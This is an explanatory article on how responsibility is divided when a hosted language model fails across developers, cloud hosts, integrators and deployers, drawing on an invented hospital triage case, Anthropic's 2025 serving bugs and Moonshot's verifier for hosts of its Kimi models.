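# Who is responsible when an AI system fails across several infrastructure providers

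## Who does what when one firm builds a model and others run it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many office tools, often reach their users through several companies. One firm trains the model by setting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Running the finished model takes specialised chips, so other firms, mostly cloud companies, often run it on their own servers. A software company then builds the model into a product, and a bank, school or hospital buys the product for its staff. When the product does harm, the jobs of finding the faulty part, reporting the failure, answering regulators' questions and paying the injured person can fall to four different parties.

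The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its servers and answers requests. The integrator builds the model into a product and sells the product. The deployer uses the product in its own work, which is also what the word means in the EU AI Act. One company can fill several of these roles. If a developer publishes its model's parameters (an open-weight model), anyone with enough hardware can become a host. Usage varies in the literature. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model and "user" for the organisation at the end of the chain.

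In this invented example, two hosts, one in Frankfurt and one in Virginia, run a US developer's model. A Dutch integrator sells it as an emergency triage assistant, which helps nurses decide who needs a doctor first, and a Belgian hospital uses it. The integrator's software sends each request to Frankfurt if there is room and to Virginia otherwise. One night a nurse enters the details of a patient with signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the request goes to Virginia. The model produces the instruction that should page a doctor, but a faulty set-up at the Virginia host drops it without an error message. No doctor comes for two hours, and the patient suffers lasting kidney damage.

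### One request, there and back

The nurse's entry goes first to the integrator's software, which puts it into a longer request. Besides the patient's details, the request contains a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's words) and a list of tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software, and the one used here pages the doctor on duty. The model cannot page anyone itself. It can only produce a tool call, which is text that names the tool and fills in details such as the bed number. Other software has to recognise that text and act on it.

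The integrator controls the system prompt it writes, the tools, the choice of host and what its software does with the answer. It sees everything it sends and receives, but may not see everything the model reads. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, each organisation along the chain can add instructions but can see only its own.

The host runs the request through its serving stack, the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer. The software converts the request into one long string in the format the model was trained on, runs the model on the chips and collects the output. A parser then scans the output for tool calls and passes them on separately from the ordinary text. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the setting "required" forces the model to produce at least one call, in valid form. According to vLLM's *Tool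 Calling*, under "auto" the model generates freely, the parser extracts what it can, and the details in a call may be malformed.

A triage assistant will usually run on "auto", because most patients need no alert. In the example, the Virginia parser matches only the markers that the model's previous version put around a call. It therefore finds no call, discards the passage and returns the rest, a summary of symptoms that looks like the answer for a patient who needs no alert. Real mismatches can be as bad or worse. In the tests behind vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls at first got through. The integrator could have guarded against this by defining a second tool meaning "no alert needed" and requiring a call every time. An answer without a call would then have stood out as an error.

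The developer controls the parameters, the format of the tool calls and the advice it gives hosts on running the model. It plays no part in handling a request and may not see it. The cloud company AWS hosts other firms' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock, and its *Data retention* page states that developers do not receive customers' prompts or outputs there. Some developers require human review of that content, but AWS carries it out. For two models from the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them. For Claude Opus 4.8 it keeps nothing. An earlier version of the page described a setting that let AWS share the data with developers, which customers had to turn on for certain models. What a developer can see therefore depends partly on contract terms, which change over time.

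The integrator's software sends the answer back to the nurse's screen. The hospital controls who uses the assistant, how it trains them and whether anyone rechecks patients the assistant has not flagged, but the screen is the only part of the chain it sees.

To locate the fault afterwards, an engineer needs records from more than one of these firms. In *Troubleshooting tool calls*, a guide for users of its serving software Dynamo, NVIDIA asks for the full request, the full response with a record of each fragment of text the model produced, the software versions, and the command that launched the server, including its parser setting. With these, NVIDIA's engineers can usually rebuild the raw output and tell whether the model, the parser's configuration or the parser's logic went wrong. In the triage case, the integrator holds the request and the response, provided it kept them and had asked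 for the detailed record beforehand. The Virginia host holds the software versions and the launch command.

For privacy, a hospital has good reason to prefer a host that stores no patient data, but such a host cannot later produce the raw output. If the Virginia host does store the output and follows AWS's rule for cross-region requests, the copy is kept in Virginia, where the request ran, and not in Europe.

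### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see of its supply chain. A firm generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. The Belgian hospital knows the integrator and may know whose model is inside the product, but it may never have heard of the Virginia host. The developer knows both hosts but is three steps away from the hospital.

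The chain can also differ from one request to the next. The alert would have gone out if Frankfurt had had room that night, so an engineer who repeats the request the next morning may well find nothing wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues think this damages risk assessment, on which much AI regulation relies. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how the developer made the model and what people will use it for, and often no firm knows enough about both. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the builder of a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks and go into many products) may not know how others will adapt it. Reed and colleagues add that firms may withhold what they know for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when components are combined. The triage fault is an example, since the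 parser worked with the older model and the newer model works in Frankfurt.

Researchers differ on how far engineering can fix this. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that would make a failure easy to isolate. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, are more hopeful, and regard tracing harm back through reused models as a solvable technical problem. NVIDIA's list suggests that a single dropped tool call can be traced, so long as the records exist. Getting those records is harder. A large host depends little on any one customer, and Cobbe and colleagues note that smaller customers usually get a standard contract. A Dutch software company may therefore have no right to see a launch command in Virginia.

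Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, wants regulators to require information to flow both ways along the supply chain. Hospitals need to know how a system was developed, and they need a way to report faults to the supplier that can fix them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that hosts check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do, though they expect this to let hosts see only a step or two further along the chain. Researchers have still done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

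### The problem of many hands

The underlying difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

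Responsibility depends largely on which excuses count. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" and argues that anyone who accepts it from one person must accept it from the next, until no one is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent, or if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The Virginia host did not know that its parser was dropping calls, but a competent host knows that parsers can fail and tests for it, so its ignorance is a weak excuse. The same objection applies to the integrator.

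Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem of many hands to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and software companies owning their products while disclaiming liability for them. As Cooper and colleagues restate her argument, the number of people involved grows within a company, across modules written by different teams, between programs that rely on one another, and where software meets hardware. The most visible cause of a mishap may then be far from where somebody made the decision. In the triage case, the visible cause is a nurse who left a very sick patient waiting, while the decision was a setting in a launch command.

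Vendors typically shipped the software Nissenbaum discussed in 1996 on disks, but a hosted model stays on the supplier's machines after the sale, and the supplier can change it at any time. This also limits Thompson's remedy of naming particular people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that duty. A hospital or a host can do that internally, but the triage chain has five organisations in four countries, and nobody in it has the authority to appoint an overseer for the whole chain.

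Someone can still be responsible when many parties contribute to a failure. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The triage case looks like fragmentation because the host dropped the call, the integrator did not check for missing calls, and the hospital may have relied too heavily on a screen that showed no alert.

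### Four meanings of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can ask at least four things about the injured patient, and the answers need not name the same party. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that covers three of them: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, and being legally liable. (Their remaining category, moral responsibility, is Thompson's subject.)

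Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory for what caused a failure: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. One such set for the triage injury contains a patient in urgent need, a hospital that relies on alerts, software with no check for a missing call, and the dropped call. Without the dropped call, the other conditions would not suffice, so the host's set-up is a cause. The integrator's missing check also passes the test, and arguably so does the developer's decision to supply the model at all, but the test does not rank these causes.

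A duty to prevent or report a failure attaches to a role before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be clear, suited to its context, achievable for the party that bears it, and compatible with that party's other duties. The Belgian hospital could not meet a rule that made it verify parser settings in Virginia, though the host easily could. A party that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to report, simply because the law names it.

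**Owing compensation.** Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows an exception, since the law can hold one party liable for another's conduct even if the first party did not help cause the harm. Employers, for example, may have to pay for their employees' mistakes. So the party that owes the triage patient money is not necessarily the host that dropped the call.

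**Having to explain it.** Cooper and colleagues take this meaning from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A party is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can question it, judge it and perhaps punish it. They note that the accountable party may not have directly caused the harm, and may be chosen for its money, its place in a hierarchy or its ability to explain. In the triage case, that ability may be missing. The hospital will turn to the integrator it bought from, which cannot explain what happened inside another firm's servers.

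When several parties owe compensation, the law also has to settle how much the injured person can demand from each. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can make any one party pay the whole loss, and that party must then claim the others' shares from them, which is called recourse. An integrator that seeks recourse from the Virginia host would have to prove what the parser did that night, and the host would hold most of the evidence.

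## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

For six weeks in August and September 2025, some users of Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic, got worse answers than they should have. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in how it served the models. The fullest account is the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

At the time, customers could use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. The models ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic wants equally good answers from all of them, so it has to check any change to the serving software on every chip and platform.

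### The three faults

The first fault began on 5 August and affected Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was preparing a version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and had set up separate servers for it. Some shorter requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why the servers handled them badly. At first this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a user's first question would probably answer the follow-up questions too. Some people therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

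Anthropic's figures for the three platforms measure different things. The highest, 16%, is the share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August, apparently on Anthropic's own service. The Bedrock figure, 0.18% of all Sonnet 4 requests there, is also a peak, but Anthropic does not say what period it covers. The Vertex AI figure, under 0.0004% of requests, covers the whole period from 27 August to 16 September, so the rate in the worst hour there could have been much higher. The rates still differ greatly, at 160,000, 1,800 and fewer than four misrouted requests per million.

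All three figures count requests that reached the wrong server, not bad answers. They also understate how many people the fault affected, since about 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a wrong setting on the TPU servers for its own service. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The setting caused an error in a speed optimisation, which occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up within English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. According to *Anthropic status*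 by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic had already reported serving faults that affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, which fits these dates.

The third fault was in how the software picked the most likely tokens. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps nonsense out of the answer by taking only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. The software first has to rank the tokens, but their probabilities are spread across the dozens of chips that run the model. To save time, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. Methods of this kind typically split the list into buckets, keep the highest entry in each and sort only those entries. They can miss some of the less likely candidates, but the most likely token should always survive because it is the highest in its bucket.

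In December 2024 Anthropic found that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. For example, if one step held the top probability as 0.4005 and another held a rounded copy, 0.4004, a filter that kept only tokens at or above 0.4005 would discard the top token. Engineers added a workaround.

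On 26 August 2025 engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which made the shortcut return completely wrong results for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were running. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

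Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. The compiler was Google's, so Anthropic sent the engineers responsible for it a short program that reproduced the bug. Anthropic did not have to wait for their repair because it could stop using the faulty operation.

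| Fault | Models | Anthropic's own service | Vertex AI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Began 5 August; fix started 4 September, complete by 16 September | Began 27 August; fix complete by 16 September | Began 12 August; fix complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Began 25 August; ended 28 August (Opus models) and 2 September (Sonnet 4) | No effect | No effect |
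| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Began 25 or 26 August; change undone 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | No effect | No effect |

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. By then the faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at a different rate on each platform, so the reports contradicted one another and seemed to show a random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

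Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It may write one wrong token in a program, correct the error a few lines later and still pass the test. Anthropic also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive ones and promised to run them continuously on its live systems, where a routing fault would show up.

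InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticized this plan for its apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable, because a unit test can check whether a short request reaches a short-context server or whether a function returns the highest number in a list. Such a test might still have missed the compiler bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes.

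Privacy controls slowed the work too. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The hospital in the triage example faces the same trade-off between privacy and investigating failures when it prefers a host that stores nothing. Anthropic plans to build better tools for investigating the problems users report, without weakening the privacy controls.

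In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison quotes, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so he saw no way for the model's behaviour to drift. Each of the 2025 faults arose in the software and settings around the model file, so Claude's answers could get worse without any change to the file itself.

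### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained that Claude had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause this time was three separate changes the company had made to Claude Code, and its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and the systems that run the model were unaffected.

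On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, and withdrew it on 20 April after broader testing showed a 3% drop in quality on one test.

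Anthropic was the developer, host and integrator, and here it failed as integrator. An integrator that called the model directly would have kept getting normal answers. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building products on Claude, so some other firms' products may have had the same faults.

Claude Code users had better evidence than most customers of a hosted model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude was editing code sooner, researching it less beforehand, and reasoning less deeply. Her findings largely match the causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's account does not support every claim she made.

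Such an audit can show that behaviour changed, but not why. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said that users had made it possible to find the faults by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

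### What a cloud customer could have proved alone

In 2025 Anthropic could trace faults across several platforms because it controlled the serving software. It could compare complaints with its own list of recent changes and undo a change it only suspected of causing a fault, as it did for Sonnet 4.

It is less clear how far that control extended into Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic counted misdirected requests on both and gave dates for its fix there. Yet according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, developers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. Perhaps Anthropic supplied the software and AWS installed it. That would also explain why Bedrock got the complete fix two days later, but Anthropic does not describe the arrangement. Bedrock has since moved to Mantle, AWS's own engine for running models. According to AWS's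 *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, nobody can install an update without a verified signature, and even AWS's staff cannot log in to the machines or read customers' prompts. A developer's fix would now presumably have to go through AWS's release process.

That leaves the customer's own records as the main evidence about individual answers. Bedrock can record every request and response for a customer, but the customer has to turn this on, according to AWS's *Capability 1. Providing developers and data scientists with secure access*, and neither AWS nor the developer can see the records. A customer with such a log could have shown what Claude answered, but not that a request had gone to a server meant for another version of the model. Similarly, the integrator's log in the triage case cannot show that the Virginia host dropped a call.

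Statistics would have helped customers very little in detecting the fault. Suppose that 5% of a customer's answers are normally bad and that the wrong server doubles this to 10%. When misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of requests, the customer's overall rate of bad answers would have risen from 5% to 5.009%. To detect that rise at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the customer would need to grade about 92 million answers from before the fault and as many from during it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 12,500 from each period would be enough, but even on Anthropic's own service the rate was that high for only an hour. Sticky routing might have produced a run of bad answers in one conversation, which a person could notice, but such a run can have other causes.

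Testers often check a host by sending the same prompts to it and to the developer's own service, as they did with Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. In late August 2025 Anthropic's own service had the most faults, so a customer who ran that test on Bedrock would probably have wrongly concluded that Bedrock was fine.

Outright errors are much easier for customers to trace than degraded answers, because failed requests can be counted, while degraded answers come back marked as successes. On 30 March 2026 AssemblyAI, which gives its own customers access to Claude through Bedrock, reported in *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) that Bedrock was returning more errors than usual. It was able to name the host while the problem was still going on.

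Cloud customers in 2025 also got little warning. Anthropic's public status notice *Model output quality* (2025) described two of the faults on 9 September but listed only the company's own services as affected, so it gave Bedrock customers no reason to check old answers. The postmortem, published eight days later, gave the figures for Bedrock and Vertex AI, but customers had no independent way to check them.

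It can also be unclear whom to ask. According to Google Cloud, Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google's platform, so a customer there may have to complain to Anthropic about an answer even though Anthropic did not run the server.

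## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights (parameters) of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. After Kimi K2 came out in 2025, Moonshot received many user reports about the accuracy of its tool calls and found that accuracy varied widely between hosts. Unlike Anthropic, which could search its own servers when Claude's answers got worse, Moonshot could not search the hosts' machines, so it published a test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, that compares each host's answers with those of Moonshot's own service.

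### Why the same weights give different answers

Hosts choose their own sampling settings or let customers choose them. Some benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, looked oddly low. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong settings. Moonshot began to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service, but other hosts did not have to do the same.

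A host can also ignore a customer's settings. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on competition mathematics problems. Several hosts scored 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used medium effort instead. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure also scored 93.3%.

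Numerical precision also matters. Many hosts round each parameter to fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7% in the same test. However, the host isn't always the one that lowers the precision. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the developer itself releases that model in a 4-bit format.

The remaining differences are in the parser and the chat template, the code that turns a conversation and its list of tools into the string the model reads. Fireworks, which hosts Kimi models, warns in *The Benchmark Gap* that quality can suffer because the published template differs from what the developer runs on its own service.

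### How the verifier scores a host

Moonshot sends the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to the host. It then checks whether the host called a tool on the same requests as its own service did. It also measures schema accuracy, the percentage of the host's tool calls that fit the format specified in the request.

The first measure is an F1 score, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. When a developer ran K2 on vLLM, precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%:

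F1 = (2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524) / (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 1.3973 / 1.6720 = 0.8357, or 83.57%

The model called a tool 1,325 times on vLLM and 1,274 times on Moonshot's service. The percentages imply that it called a tool on both for 1,086 requests, only on vLLM for 239, and only on Moonshot's service for 188.

The 188 missed calls are less alarming given that the model chooses its words partly at random, so results vary between runs even on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot ran that service several times and got an average F1 of 84% and a lowest score of 82.71%, so it accepts anything above 80%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the pass mark is 73%.

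F1 penalizes unnecessary tool calls less when the official service calls tools often. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests for K2 Thinking, so a host that called one on every request would have scored 66%, only seven points below the pass mark. One host, Chutes, made 3,657 calls and scored 68.10%. Neither measure checks whether the details in a call are right, so a call that sent the doctor to the wrong bed would pass.

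Some of Moonshot's results for the September 2025 version of K2, from tests on 15 November 2025, show why it needs both measures:

| Where the model ran | Tool calls | Well-formed calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
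| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

On Together AI, the model called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. On Groq, all of its calls were well formed, but it called tools on the wrong requests too often.

### Three faults between the model and vLLM

The developer who ran K2 on vLLM initially got far worse results than these. The model attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 succeeded. On Moonshot's own service, 1,286 calls succeeded and none failed. The developer then bypassed vLLM's template step and built the prompt by hand, and most of the failures disappeared. vLLM describes three causes.

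Most of the missing calls occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the text instead of answering the user's message. Chat templates have an option that adds this marker. Moonshot's code accepted the option only through a catch-all for extra settings. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template's code declares by name, so it silently dropped the option. Moonshot changed its published files to declare the option and submitted a change to vLLM so that it would pass on standard options even when the code does not declare them by name.

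A smaller number of failures came from conversations with an earlier message that had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list. Moonshot's template could handle only plain text there, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

vLLM's parser caused the remaining failures. Every tool call has an identifier, which in Moonshot's format looks like "functions.search:2". If older calls in the conversation had identifiers in another form, the model sometimes copied that form and wrote "search:2". The parser tried to split the identifier at a full stop, found none and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service renames old identifiers before they reach the model, and Moonshot advised hosts and users to do the same. It also corrected the identifiers in its test requests, which had come from its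 own service. The developer proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

The table in vLLM's article shows 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 after Moonshot's fixes, with 318 errors. The article's text gives slightly different figures, 971 valid calls and 316 errors, perhaps from another run. Moonshot's published results match the table.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating a call to any unlisted tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The difference between 76% and 100% therefore came largely from a safeguard that Moonshot ran on its own service and had not published with the weights.

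Fault for the first cause is hard to assign. vLLM dropped undeclared options for security reasons, and Moonshot's code did accept the option. Both choices were defensible, and the failure appeared only when a host ran the two together. A host that tested even a few dozen tool calls before launch would have noticed it.

### The 2026 verifier and newer results

In April 2026, with the release of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot published a broader test called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It has six checks:

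- A preliminary check that the host enforces Moonshot's limits on temperature, top-p and similar settings. The host must pass this before the others start.
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro, which uses varied images to test how the host prepares them for the model.
- AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems with long answers. These expose damage from reduced precision, and faults in the host's store of intermediate results, that short tests miss.
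- The tool-call test described above.
- SWE-Bench, in which the model works on programming tasks as an agent. Moonshot has not released its version because it depends on a special test environment.

Moonshot took about 15 hours to run the suite on two servers with eight NVIDIA chips each. It also promised to publish a leaderboard and to give hosts early access to new models so they could find faults before customers did.

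DigitalOcean, a cloud company, described its own results on Moonshot's tests when it began hosting the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. There were 30 failures at first, 26 of them because DigitalOcean's service lacked a feature that lets customers add a tool partway through a conversation. Its software forwarded the added tool to vLLM, which ignored it, so the model could not call the tool and the customer got no error message. After DigitalOcean built the feature and fixed some smaller faults, every test passed.

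A month earlier, NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reported tests of Kimi K2.6 on NVIDIA's own serving software. With the release version, 22 of 36 requests failed. Eighteen of these failures were in the parser or in how the software returned the answer, and three were timeouts. After changes to the software, only two requests failed. NVIDIA attributed both to the model, which had asked a question instead of doing the task. The model's weights were the same throughout, so nearly all the original failures came from the serving software.

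Constrained tool calls are no longer limited to Moonshot's service, since vLLM can now enforce the format for K3. But DigitalOcean found that under "auto", the setting a triage assistant would normally use, enforcement works only if the customer describes the tool in a particular strict form. In *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM warns that K3 occasionally writes a call in a format the K3 parser cannot read, and the software then returns an empty list of calls. It advises integrators to retry or use a fallback.

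### What a comparison can miss

A dishonest host could pass Moonshot's test by sending the test requests to a faithful copy of the model and everything else to a cheaper one. Half of the requests are public, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages 2,000 of them for anyone to run, so the host could check incoming requests against that list. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that keeping the requests secret only delays this, because the host sees each one when it arrives. Moonshot could at least compare a host's scores on the public and private halves, since a host that knew only the public list should do worse on the private half.

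An honest host can also adapt its service to the test. DigitalOcean considered forcing K3 to call a tool whenever tools were available. This would have raised its score because a call was always the right response in that test set. DigitalOcean rejected the idea because the model would have made unnecessary calls in real conversations.

A difference from the official service is also not always a fault. Wu and colleagues compared six hosts of a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed by more than chance would explain, but the size of the difference had little to do with the model's accuracy on hard science questions. Wu and colleagues add that text alone cannot show which component changed, or whether anyone changed it on purpose. *DiFR* (2025), which tested five hosts of a Llama model, notes that a harmless difference in the template can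 raise a host's divergence score.

The comparison also depends on the official service being correct and staying available. During Claude's 2025 faults, the developer's own service was the worst affected. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* (2026) reports that Moonshot plans to withdraw its remaining K2 models by the end of December, which would leave testers with only stored answers to compare against.

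Moonshot AI also competes with the hosts it grades. When it added K2 Thinking to the verifier, it also promoted its own service as better at tool calls (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*). The code and half of the requests are public, so hosts can check much of the result themselves.

### Testing the Virginia host

Suppose the Dutch integrator takes 100 stored cases in which the assistant should have paged a doctor and sends them to the Frankfurt host, the Virginia host and the developer's own service. It turns off automatic host selection so that no Virginia requests are routed to Frankfurt. The Frankfurt host and the developer's service each return an alert in 95 cases, while the Virginia host returns no alerts.

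That would mean the fault lies in something the Virginia host does differently, because the model, the system prompt and the tool are the same in all three places. Only the host's raw output would show whether the parser or the template caused it.

The comparison would be good evidence about the patient's case, but not proof. The model skips the alert in 5 of 100 cases even on a healthy host, so there is a 5% chance that it never produced one that night. The integrator would also need the launch command to show that the Virginia host was using the same parser setting when the request arrived. If the host had corrected the setting before the test, the comparison would show nothing wrong.

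A partial fault would be much harder to attribute to the host. If Virginia lost only 5% of its alerts, then out of 10,000 urgent patients, the model would produce no alert for 500 and the host would drop the alerts for about 475 of the other 9,500. The chance that the host caused any one missing alert would then be about 49%.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes that a host commit in advance to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rules, and then prove that this configuration produced a given answer. These components do not include the parser, so such a proof might not reveal a dropped tool call.

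### Who answers for an open-weight model

The licence may be the only agreement between Moonshot and a K2 host. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets anyone run the model and sell access to it, and disclaims all warranties and liability. Its one unusual condition requires very large products to display the name "Kimi K2". It sets no quality standard for hosts. EU law also exempts some open-source software from its duties.

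Moonshot AI took more control with K3, whose licence requires companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could make passing the verifier a condition of these agreements, though the licence does not mention the verifier. Like the K2 licence, the K3 licence disclaims liability.

Customers can buy the same model from hosts with very different ties to its developer. Together AI (2026) announced a partnership with Moonshot and advertises K3's quality as "validated by Moonshot". Together's 99% guarantee for reserved capacity covers uptime, so it presumably doesn't apply when the service returns answers without their tool calls. By contrast, *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the host Umans, reports that Umans downloaded the weights on the day of release, with no briefing from Moonshot and no revenue sharing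 in either direction. Umans ran 44 of its own tool-call tests on its production set-up, and 42 passed.

The host has the strongest duty to catch these faults because it chooses the hardware, software and settings, is paid for the answers, and can run a free test in less than a day. Moonshot also has a narrower responsibility, because fixing two of the three vLLM faults required changes to its own files, and hosts cannot copy safeguards that it keeps private.

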